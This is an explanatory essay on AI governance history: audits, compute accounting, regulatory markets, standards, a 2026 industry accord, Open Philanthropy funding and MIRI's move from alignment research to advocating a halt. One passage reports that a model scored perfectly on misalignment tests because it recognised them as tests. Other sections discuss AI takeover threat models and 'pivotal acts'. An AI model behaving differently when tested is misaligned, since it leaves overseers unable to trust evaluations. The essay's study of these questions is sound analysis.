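- Hardware mechanisms concern the computers. They are security features in AI chips, precise measurement of compute, and public money for academics' compute, so that people with no financial stake can test what companies say.

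The next table works through one mechanism of each type, with invented claims.

| Mechanism | Claim | Evidence | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | The model refuses at least 99% of requests for help with weapons | Its answers to new requests | An independent auditor with private access to the model |
| Audit trail | The car's emergency brake was on, and engineers had tested it since the last software change | Time-stamped records of changes, tests and driving | An official accident investigator |
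| Compute measurement | The company trained one large model this quarter, using 10²⁵ operations | Number of chips, dates and records of use | An auditor with access to the data centre's records |

An outside auditor might write 500 new requests. If the claim is true, the model should help with about five, so if it helps with 20, the claim is almost certainly false. The auditor may need to see commercial secrets to do this work, and can be trusted with them more easily than a rival.

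An audit trail is a log of the steps in designing, testing and running a system, somewhat like an aircraft's flight recorder. After a car crash, investigators can use it to check whether the brakes were tested after the last software change and whether the emergency brake was switched on. In the case of Uber's fatal crash, a good log would have shown who switched off the emergency brake and when. The log is useful only if the company cannot secretly alter it. In 2020, nuclear power and other industries already had standards for such records, but AI had none.

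Suppose a company reports using 10²⁵ operations to train a model. It has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they averaged a third of that speed over 90 days. The chips performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the auditor can ask what the company did with the other 1.6 × 10²⁵, which would be enough to train another model larger than the declared one. The company might show that the chips were serving customers. If the chips averaged only 20% of top speed, the unexplained amount falls to about 0.6 × 10²⁵. Brundage and colleagues wanted a laboratory to measure the compute used in one project in great detail, because developers had no standard way of counting it.

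Brundage and colleagues said all this would bring incremental improvements. Narrow claims are easier to check than the broad ones people care about, so a model that passes the test on weapons requests may still be dangerous in other ways. Customers may not demand evidence even when it is available. When someone shows that a claim is false, the people it harms may lack the power to make the company change. Brundage and colleagues concluded that governments would have to require evidence for important claims.

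Checking compliance is harder still between countries, since no higher authority can punish a state that breaks an agreement. According to the report, arms control works best when the line between permitted and forbidden weapons is clear, the horror of a weapon outweighs its military value, states can check one another's compliance, and only a few states need to join. With military AI, the line is hard to draw and compliance is hard to check.

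### Private regulators with a public licence

Auditing AI takes expertise that many governments lack, and someone has to pay for it. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a way to supply both the expertise and the money. A government would set a target outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), argues that such a market would also bring industry's practical knowledge into regulation, so that governments do not concentrate on a few politically prominent risks.

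However, a developer might choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield cite research on credit ratings, where rating agencies often collect their fees from the borrowers they rate. To prevent this, the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients do too much harm. This could work well for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for the government to compare regulators.

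Regulatory markets, in which the government sets required outcomes and private regulators decide how to meet them, would work badly for catastrophes. Suppose the government wants the yearly chance of a catastrophe to stay below 1%, and a lax regulator lets it reach 5%. There is still about a 60% chance that ten years will pass without one, leaving the lax regulator with the same clean record as a strict one. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to get from them. Brundage and colleagues mentioned regulatory markets as one way to fund audits, but thought private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it.

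### Requiring what nobody can measure

Each of these proposals assumes that someone can define what counts as safe enough. Cihon wanted an international standard for measuring AI capabilities, but accepted that the fundamental research had to come first. Brundage and colleagues wrote that there were not yet established techniques for auditing AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found broad agreement that standards matter for the safety of the most advanced AI, but little clarity about which type is needed.

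A premature standard could also do harm, because a company can treat passing it as proof of safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have passed a standard that required a score under 1% on tests for misaligned behaviour, but its perfect score reflected its skill at recognising tests.

Cihon proposed starting with procedures. Before a project began, researchers would fill in a checklist recording what the system should do, what they had done to make it robust, and how they would check its behaviour. Later standards could define high-risk projects, set precautions for each level of risk, and require outside certification. None of this depends on a pass mark. For example, a standard could have required Anthropic to find out whether its model could tell when it was being tested and record the answer, even though nobody knows what score is safe.

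Other industries work in a similar way. The operator of a nuclear power station writes an assurance case, a documented argument that the station is safe, with evidence for each step, and a regulator decides whether the argument is convincing. Koen Holtman had made much the same point about medical equipment in his reply to Critch.

Procedures work well against negligence because they expose a developer that never looked for a problem, but they do much less about a danger that nobody can detect. A developer could complete every item on the checklist and still release a model that deceives its overseers. The reply therefore justifies starting on standards early, but better measurement is still needed.

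### What exists in 2026

Standards for procedures came first. In 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies how an organisation should manage its work on AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a growing collection of standards on telecommunications, management and responsible practice. These come close to the process standards Cihon described, but they mostly concern organisations that build or use AI in general, and few deal with the largest training runs.

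European law gives standards more force than trade rules do. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a developer that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The bodies writing these standards, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the standards were not ready.

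California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes some verifiable claims mandatory. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. The law does not require companies to hire an outside auditor. A 2024 bill would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it.

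The accord that President Trump and six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes outside audits, as Brundage and colleagues had recommended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company should monitor what its models can do during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and then an independent auditor or evaluator does the same. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, much as Cihon had suggested that laboratories could write their own first and later pass them to an international body.

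The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor or testing method. Private assessors can therefore compete for the companies' business, as in Clark and Hadfield's market, but no government sets the outcome or licenses them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter rules for assessors, but the accord does not clearly answer her question. If the auditors' reports go only to the board, they do little to reassure a rival.

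Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could see more than an auditor who arrives when the work is finished. Their access is a stronger form of the private access that Brundage and colleagues wanted for auditors, and it extends to internal training and testing, which the market pressures Cihon described barely affect. But as long as a company can narrow that access, as Mowshowitz thought had already happened, it also decides which of its claims the evaluators can check.

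## How money, staff and career advice moved

Writing standards, auditing developers and tracking chips all require funding and trained people, so if the arguments for governance persuaded people who worried about AI risk, their budgets and career choices should have changed. The records mostly indicate that donors and researchers added governance to technical work that was also growing, rather than moving from alignment to governance, though governance seems to have grown faster.

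### The main donor's views in 2016

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was probably the largest donor to work on AI risk. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the organization planned to make the subject a major priority that year.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that researchers could already work on important technical problems that might help prevent accidents, but he thought only "preliminarily" that there was also useful work to do on misuse, strategy and policy. He thought regulating AI at that time would probably not help and might do harm by slowing useful systems or driving research underground or abroad. He also worried that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to attract attention to it, which could lead to bad regulation. He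 was still interested in supporting analysts who could judge when regulation made sense, even if they advised against it for the foreseeable future.

Governance was therefore among Open Philanthropy's aims from the start, but in a small and cautious role. Some of its staff soon wanted to give governance more attention. In a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, its program officer for AI risk, Daniel Dewey, discussed "strategic risks" first because he thought effective altruists had historically given them less emphasis. He meant risks from how governments and other powerful groups might react to the prospect of transformative AI.

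### Where the grants went

In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's governance grants, listed 37 grants it had made at least partly to support AI governance. He also guessed how much of each grant went toward that purpose.

| Year | Over 90% for governance | 35–90% | Under 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2016 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
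| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 3 |

The number of grants is a poor guide to the amount of money. Open Philanthropy once gave CNAS $24,350 to plan possible projects, and that counts as one grant, as does the $55 million over five years it gave to found CSET, the only 2019 grant that went almost entirely to governance (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). According to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, Open Philanthropy had by then given over $110 million to work on AI risk, including the $55 million. The CSET grant was therefore about as large as all its earlier technical and governance funding in the field combined. Open Philanthropy later gave CSET another $8 million.

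Open Philanthropy kept funding technical research alongside this work. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, it reported that it had continued to fund MIRI and Ought, another research group, in the year of the CSET grant. It also gave $2.3 million that year to new members of its fellowship for doctoral students in AI, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page. It gave the 2020 fellows about the same amount, while Dafoe's group received $450,000 that year, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support*. In 2021 it promised the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group where Critch worked, $11 million over five years, or $2.2 million a year, a fifth of what CSET was getting.

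Fear of misaligned AI drove less of the governance work than these sums suggest. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* describes a centre for analysing the national security implications of AI and other new technologies. Muehlhauser wrote that relatively few people in AI governance shared his focus on transformative AI, and that he funded work likely to help even when the people doing it didn't share that focus. Much of the money went to security and technology policy experts who had never worked on alignment, so it didn't draw them away from alignment research.

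### Why the donor was cautious about policy

Muehlhauser thought governance could matter enormously. His example was a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union, which the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991. Its report strongly impressed Senator Sam Nunn, who, with Senator Richard Lugar, introduced a law to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The case shows how much a policy grant can achieve, but it is little evidence of how often such grants succeed, because Muehlhauser chose it for its success.

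His main difficulty was what he called sign uncertainty, meaning that achieving a goal might make things worse. Stricter rules in the United States and Europe could reduce the risk of a catastrophe or shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected benefit drops to 20 units, at $50,000 each. That is still positive, but a donor who can buy benefits for $30,000 a unit elsewhere should turn the grant down.

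Muehlhauser ran into this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment, which is why he mostly funded research, training and advice, and seldom campaigns for a particular law. By 2021 he was struggling to spend governance money as fast as he wanted. Few people shared his concerns and had the necessary skills, and more money would not have settled disagreements among experienced strategists over questions as basic as whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer.

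### Dafoe's group and the advice to newcomers

GovAI, Dafoe's Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, had five full-time researchers and one and a half project managers in 2018. That year, Open Philanthropy renewed its funding for GovAI's host, the Future of Humanity Institute, with a grant of £13.3 million. Muehlhauser put the share for governance at under 35%, or at most about £4.7 million.

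GovAI later left the university. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.5 million over two years, through a charity called the Centre for Effective Altruism, for research and training newcomers. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, while GovAI had about 40 staff by 2025. That growth partly reflects Dafoe's view that a young field benefits more from training people than from publishing papers.

In his 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe described governance as following technical safety with a delay, which would mean it was catching up with safety and not replacing it. In 2015, safety was so marginal that a doctoral student and his supervisor discovered their shared interest in it only at a conference in Puerto Rico. By the Asilomar meeting of January 2017, safety research was flourishing, and several participants said that AI strategy was where safety had been two years before.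 Dafoe thought both fields had grown for the same reasons, above all Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the victories of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but that AI researchers had noticed the problem before social scientists and officials did.

The interview appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Dafoe suggested that listeners learn what the field was working on, then ask where their background, interests and ideas gave them an advantage. He did not tell them to look for the single most neglected problem. Following his advice, a machine-learning student would probably stay in alignment and a political scientist would try governance. Open Philanthropy funded 80,000 Hours in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and Muehlhauser guessed each time that governance accounted for less than 35% of the grant. He also listed 80,000 Hours' career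 guides, podcast episodes and job listings on AI governance among the work he had found helpful.

Early advisers did not think that governance could absorb many people at once. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Carrick Flynn argued that some basic questions were still too ill-defined for most researchers to work on. If strategists clarified them late, there might be little time to put many talented people to work. He therefore wanted the community to be ready to mobilise quickly, and said it already needed strategy researchers, managers and administrators. Flynn later marked the essay as no longer reflecting his views.

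By 2021 Muehlhauser was giving similar advice for a different reason. Nobody knew which policies to push for, so he suggested that people spend years earning credibility where the important decisions would probably be made. He named the American and Chinese governments, technology companies with a lot of compute, and perhaps a few chip firms. Open Philanthropy also set up a fellowship for people entering American technology policy. Anyone who followed this advice could move into government without first deciding that alignment research was less important.

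### Counting the people

One analyst estimated the field's full-time staff in 2022 and again in 2025, and gave both totals in a comment on the forum post *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. The third column below works backwards from 2025 using the yearly growth rates from the 2025 analysis, 21% for technical work and 30% for the rest.

| | 2022 estimate | 2025 estimate | 2022, worked back from 2025 |
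|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 300 | 600 | 340 |
| Governance, policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 230 |
| Share outside technical work | 25% | 45% | 40% |

The two published estimates suggest that governance staff grew fivefold while technical staff doubled. The 2025 growth rates suggest that governance staff only slightly more than doubled. Part of the difference arises because the later analysis covers more organisations. It also assumes that each organisation has had its present staff since its founding. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, years before the company had such a team. This assumption overstates past staff numbers and understates growth, so the true rise in governance staff probably lies between the two figures.

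Deciding who counts is harder still. The analyst found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites and LinkedIn pages to guess how many employees worked on AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that his group had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that the analysis missed many academics and Chinese institutes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose Cambridge centre was listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned transformative AI. Those two corrections would raise the technical total and lower the governance total. In 2018 Dafoe said "almost a dozen" people were working on governance at his centre, but that year's annual report listed five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates. Clarke's guess of about 60 people in 2022, which used a narrower definition of governance, is also well below 100.

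Even with generous corrections, technical research and governance work both grew, and technical research remained at least as large.

### Arguments, money and governments

Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on AI risk rose unevenly. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fits a straight line to the funder's yearly totals for 2015 to 2021 and finds an increase of about $9 million a year, after adjusting for inflation. With only seven totals, a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in nine. Muehlhauser explained that governance spending depended heavily on available staff time and which opportunities came up, so a high or low year need not reflect a change of mind.

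The best evidence that Open Philanthropy reordered its priorities comes from after 2022. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) found that technical grants had fallen from a peak in 2022 to $28 million in 2024, and that 68% of the 2024 money went to evaluations and benchmarks. Spending on all other technical work had fallen by about 80%, which implies a drop from roughly $45 million to $9 million. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Companies and regulators need those measurements, so this technical research largely serves governance.

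The analysis sorts most grants by name alone, with some acknowledged errors. It also counts a five-year grant entirely in its first year, so spending can appear to collapse while researchers are still drawing on earlier grants.

A donor could also cut technical grants without thinking the work less valuable. Critch had predicted that companies would pay for alignment research because it improved their products. One rough estimate, based on guessed team sizes and typical salaries and overheads, put four AI companies' safety spending at $32 million in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety that year. When companies pay for a type of research, a donor has reason to look for work they won't fund, such as outside scrutiny of those companies.

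Timing helps separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of better AI. Open Philanthropy first funded Dafoe in 2017 and founded CSET in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, so impressive language models cannot explain those decisions. AlphaGo may have helped, and so may American concern about China, which made a centre on AI and national security easier to justify. But Open Philanthropy acted before most governments showed much interest, and its stated reasons were those that Karnofsky, Dafoe and Muehlhauser had given.

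The larger growth came later, when other causes were stronger. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a task force on advanced AI. That was more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year, though the government did not plan to spend it all at once. Of the 500 people in the 2025 governance count, 85 worked for the European AI Office, the British AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, none of which existed in 2022. Those 85 people account for between a fifth and a third of the growth since 2022, depending on which 2022 figure is right.

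Earlier grants still affected how governments acted on their new interest in AI, since CSET researchers had already joined the Biden administration by 2021. But officials can hire staff to enforce an AI law without believing that alignment research is insufficient, and most never had to choose between alignment and governance. MIRI did have to choose, and its move from technical research to advocacy is the clearest example of an organisation switching fields, which few others in the 2025 count did.

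## The objection that governance only buys time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history trying to solve alignment itself, and in 2022 its leaders argued bluntly against relying on governance. They thought rules and agreements could delay a catastrophe, but that someone would eventually build a dangerous system anyway, and only a technical solution would change what happened next. In 2023, MIRI began to put policy ahead of research.

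### MIRI's reasoning in 2017

In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that its senior staff now expected AGI sooner than before. It responded by expanding its technical research, with plans to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. Its year-end fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, more than the $1.9 million it expected to spend that year.

In its appeal to donors, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-term future. People would need a long, stable period to decide what kind of future they wanted, and before that somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", the years in which a badly built AGI could cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with a powerful new technology, developed with the help of an AGI working on limited tasks. That AGI should have only the abilities the job required, because any others would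 make it harder to align. Its builders would need good security, a large lead and a thorough understanding of how their system solved problems. They could have that understanding only if researchers had steered the field early towards designs that people can follow.

MIRI meant its own research to help with the choice of designs. It did not plan to build an AGI, and it knew of no project that met all its conditions. In the chain, the careful project relies on its lead, not on agreements between rivals, for time to work on safety. MIRI thought other routes were less likely to succeed but still worth some of the world's effort.

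### The argument in 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, explained why he thought restraint would fail. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Four of them make up the case against relying on delay:

1. Methods and hardware spread. Researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them, and suitable chips are all over the world.
2. More and more developers therefore become able to build a dangerous system. Yudkowsky expected five others to have the ability within two years of the first.
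3. Delay ends. If the leading developers all hold back, weaker ones reach the same point later, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.
4. Nobody can learn from the worst failure, because an unaligned system at a dangerous level of ability kills everyone.

If restraint ends before researchers have an alignment method that works the first time it matters, the outcome is the same as if nobody had waited.

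Suppose training a dangerous system costs $1 billion today, and better chips and algorithms halve the cost every year. After five years it costs about $31 million, and after ten about $1 million. By then, a pact among the few companies that could afford the original price would leave out thousands of others that could afford the new one.

The claim that methods spread is well supported, since several groups reproduced GPT-2 within months. The claim about hardware is weaker, because a frontier developer still needs tens of thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. Yudkowsky gave no evidence for his figures of two years and five developers.

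The argument also assumes that the extra time would be of little use. Yudkowsky thought researchers could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He was alarmed that they had to solve it both before a deadline and on the first dangerous attempt, though he considered either condition terrible by itself. A long enough agreement would remove the deadline, even if researchers still had to succeed on the first attempt.

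The value of a delay depends on how long alignment research will take. Suppose the deadline is ten years away and alignment is equally likely to take any length of time up to 50 years. The chance of finishing in time is 20%. A two-year delay raises it to 24%, and a twenty-year delay to 60%. If alignment instead needs a century of work, neither delay is enough.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022), MIRI's executive director, estimated that the theoretical work of several researchers whom MIRI supported would take about a century at its recent pace. He allowed that a breakthrough, or fifty people instead of a handful, might shorten it. He most wanted people to work on what he called the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not.

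Soares discussed his colleagues' plans in imaginary conversations, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them. His imaginary Critch suggested getting AI companies to agree not to race. Soares answered that this became impossible around late 2015. He added that even if it were possible, the companies would still have to end the danger before outsiders caught up, and their leaders would need to tell a good plan from a bad one. He objected to government regulation on similar grounds, arguing that officials could not recognise a real solution and that the cost of building an unaligned AGI would keep falling.

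He also proposed a test. If governments could coordinate on AI later, they should already be able to coordinate on preparing for pandemics, since COVID-19 had just shown them the danger. This is a fair test of whether governments learn from warnings, but a weaker test of whether they could slow AI. Preparing for a pandemic requires building laboratories, stockpiles and supply chains, while slowing AI mostly requires forbidding or obstructing things, and governments often obstruct things unintentionally.

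Soares's objection was practical. He endorsed attempts to form an alliance and called sufficiently good global coordination "a win condition", but he thought the world was nowhere near achieving it.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky and Soares agreed with governance researchers that one aligned system is not enough while other people can still build an unaligned one. Yudkowsky's answer was a pivotal act, in which one group would use its AI to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example was using tiny machines to find and burn all the world's graphics chips. He said he did not advocate this. He used the example as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would need, because the acts he thought might work were too politically unacceptable to discuss.

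He argued that no weaker act would be enough, because a system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop a rival company from building a dangerous one six months later. This demands a lot of alignment, because the first powerful system that anyone trusts must do something enormous in the real world without a trial run.

Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that if other projects continued after someone built a safe AGI, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denied that the first company to succeed should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. He argued that long before it had an AGI, the company would probably develop other surprising abilities, which it could show to influential people outside the industry. They could then help to regulate the industry.

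Critch thought that even intending a pivotal act did harm. A company would have to hire people willing to sabotage its competitors, and such people would find it hard to trust partners or one another. Rivals would learn of the plan from staff who changed jobs, fear for their property and safety, and hurry to finish first. In the 2013 race model, the increased enmity between teams would lead them to take fewer precautions.

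He did want humanity to be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulses that disable computers, but he objected to AI companies being the ones to prepare for this. One reader replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reader said that people who favoured pivotal acts had considered governments but doubted that anyone could persuade them to act.

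Critch offered an alternative two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He imagined an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of pulse devices that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. Many states and companies would each build part of the system. Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning chips to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another reader pointed out that a pulse device might in practice be a missile, and asked what would happen if the system detected a rogue AI in China or Russia.

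Yudkowsky's questions apply to any worldwide ban, since somebody has to enforce it. But rivals have less to fear from a system that several governments build openly than from one company's plan to attack them, so Critch's argument about racing still holds. Most of the disagreement depended on whether governments would act in time, which neither of them could show.

### Technologies that people chose to slow

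In December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published the fullest reply to this pessimism, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She asked why people willing to try designing a benevolent superintelligence thought coordinating to slow AI was too ambitious. She suspected that they habitually treated any delay that couldn't last forever as worthless.

Her main evidence was a list of valuable technologies that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons. AI Impacts later investigated three of them in detail. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, credits the case studies to Jeffrey Heninger. The values below are AI Impacts' rough estimates, each spanning a factor of ten.

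| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and research ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 |

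Geoengineering is the best of the three precedents for a worldwide halt. Scientists and environmental groups have opposed even preliminary experiments, and no large country has gone ahead alone. But a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, so it would gain less from going first than an AI developer would.

Opposition to nuclear power began with local protests, and accidents helped it grow into national movements. Some countries stopped building reactors while others continued. Even a partial halt is useful, because fewer reactors mean fewer accidents. A partial halt to AI development would help much less if, as Yudkowsky thought, a single project could kill everyone.

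Vaccine trials show what can happen when some countries are more cautious than others. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. They benefited from the West's caution, but less than they might have hoped.

Two other cases on Grace's list are closer to AI in some respects. In the 1970s, biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own research and then wrote guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Their moratorium is a precedent for scientists pausing before a disaster. Hardly any country has pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, even though it might make a country more competitive and no binding worldwide treaty forbids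 it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there. This restraint is Grace's best answer to the claim that rivals always go ahead, but the advantage from modifying children would take decades to appear, while AI can provide one within months.

AI Impacts searched specifically for cases of restraint, so its cases show that restraint is possible but not how often it happens. They also don't refute the claim that delay eventually ends. Bostrom had conjectured in *Superintelligence* that people will obtain every important capability unless scientific and technological progress effectively stops, and a technology that people have held back for 50 years may still arrive. But 50 years is far more time than the year or two that Yudkowsky expected.

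*Muddling Along* also argues that rules against inventing something are much easier to enforce than rules against spreading it, because once it exists, people have the designs and can see the benefits. A halt would therefore be easier to maintain before anyone had built AGI, whereas the 2017 plan relied on a careful project building it first.

### Is it a race?

Grace also doubted that the usual model of an arms race fits AI. In her simplest version, two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs 1 unit. If only one builds, that player takes everything the other owns, worth 10 units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

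She then added a 50% chance that building destroys what both players own. A player who builds alone expects to lose 1 unit, so staying out is better. If the other player builds, a player expects to lose 6 units by building and 10 by staying out. Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and both can safely stay out if they trust each other.

In the game, both players build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and neither builds if it is above 90%. Between 45% and 90%, mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, well inside the range where both players build.

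However, Grace made up the payoffs for illustration, and her game makes extinction no worse for a player than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster passes about 8%. People who agree about the chance of disaster can therefore disagree about whether to race if they differ on how bad extinction would be compared with a rival's victory.

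A more elaborate model of hers includes a case where your rival puts everything into speed and half of any safety work you do also makes the rival's system safer. In one plausible setting, with only a 7% chance that unaligned AGI causes doom, your best choice is still to spend everything on safety and let the rival win. But this result requires a rival that uses your research, and Karnofsky had pointed out that a company that doubts the danger has little reason to use it.

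Grace thought even a year or two of delay could be very valuable, because researchers would keep working, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020. She guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown. The biggest laboratories quickly endorsed a slower pace in 2026, which partly supports her view, though no law had followed by late November.

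### Bad rules, lost allies and scarce researchers

Technical researchers objected to particular proposals as well as to governance in general. Christiano doubted that aligned systems would lead to the catastrophe Critch described, some scientists thought withholding GPT-2 was pointless, and sceptics of chip controls expected developers to find ways around them.

Soares thought officials couldn't tell real solutions from bad ones. Grace replied that they don't need to if the aim is only to slow AI down, since ignorant regulators slow whole industries every day, usually by accident. This argument works well for a general slowdown but poorly for rules meant to favour safer kinds of AI, because a regulator who misunderstands the technology could hold back the research that matters most.

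In response to Grace's essay, Rohin Shah argued that slowing down too early could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later because of "overhangs", advances that build up unused during the delay. If training stopped for two years while the computing power that developers could afford grew fourfold a year, the next training run could be 16 times as large as the last. Researchers would then face a sudden jump instead of smaller steps they could learn from. A halt that also covered chips and algorithms would avoid much of this, and Yudkowsky had said that nothing less would remove the deadline. Grace accepted that it might be better to save a slowdown for later, and thought the question could go either way.

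Raising the alarm could also alienate safety researchers' allies and leave the field to less careful competitors. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expected attempts at regulation to fail, because politicians, voters and businesses like new technology. He thought these attempts would also make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies. The blogger Scott Alexander feared that criticism would mostly discourage the most careful companies. Grace answered that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and that people outside the safety community could also make the case for slowing down.

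By 2026, Byrnes looked right about some politicians, since President Trump rejected a slowdown, but wrong about many people at the leading AI companies, who had asked Washington for help controlling the pace. Alarm had also created competitors in a way neither he nor Alexander emphasised. As Grace noted, many people who worried about AI risk had gone to work on making AI more capable, and some were running the companies.

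Yudkowsky complained that Critch's immune system was too vague to judge, and others similarly complained that governance in general offered nothing definite to mandate. Grace and Amodei proposed measures specific enough to draft as rules. Grace suggested, for example, reducing the supply of chips or agreeing in advance when laboratories should stop a line of research, and Amodei proposed a waiting period between one model and the next. None of these measures requires a finished alignment method. But a rule that stops work until it is safe requires a test of safety, so the objection still applies to such rules, as people who write standards have found.

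Soares thought talent was the scarcest resource. In his view, the alignment problem was no harder than many others, but only a handful of people were attempting its central part. He complained that most newcomers chose research that missed that part. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers. Anyone who left that group for policy work would be a real loss.

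Suppose 300 researchers have five years left, or 1,500 researcher-years of work. If 30 move to policy, the other 270 need about seven extra months to do the same amount. The move is worthwhile if it delays the deadline by more than that, assuming all the researchers are equally useful. In practice, much of the growth in governance came from people who had never worked on alignment, so alignment lost less work than this. Soares's complaint was mainly about what alignment researchers chose to study, and a delay alone would not correct that.

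### MIRI asks for a halt

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and explained why in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). It now aimed to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and to explain the danger to a wide audience. It would continue some research, but policy and communications would probably come first. By its own account, its 2017 research programme had largely failed, and it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent extinction. It drew some hope from the attention that policymakers had begun to pay to the subject since ChatGPT.

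| Question | MIRI's leaders in 2017–2022 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Will dangerous methods spread? | Yes, so restraint by a few developers only delays disaster | Yes, so the halt must be international |
| Can people learn from a fatal failure? | No | No |
| Will alignment research succeed in time? | Not on its present course | Very unlikely |
| Can governments stop AI development? | No, though people should try | Possibly, if opinion keeps changing |
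| What could end the danger? | An aligned AGI and a pivotal act | An international halt, then much better understanding |

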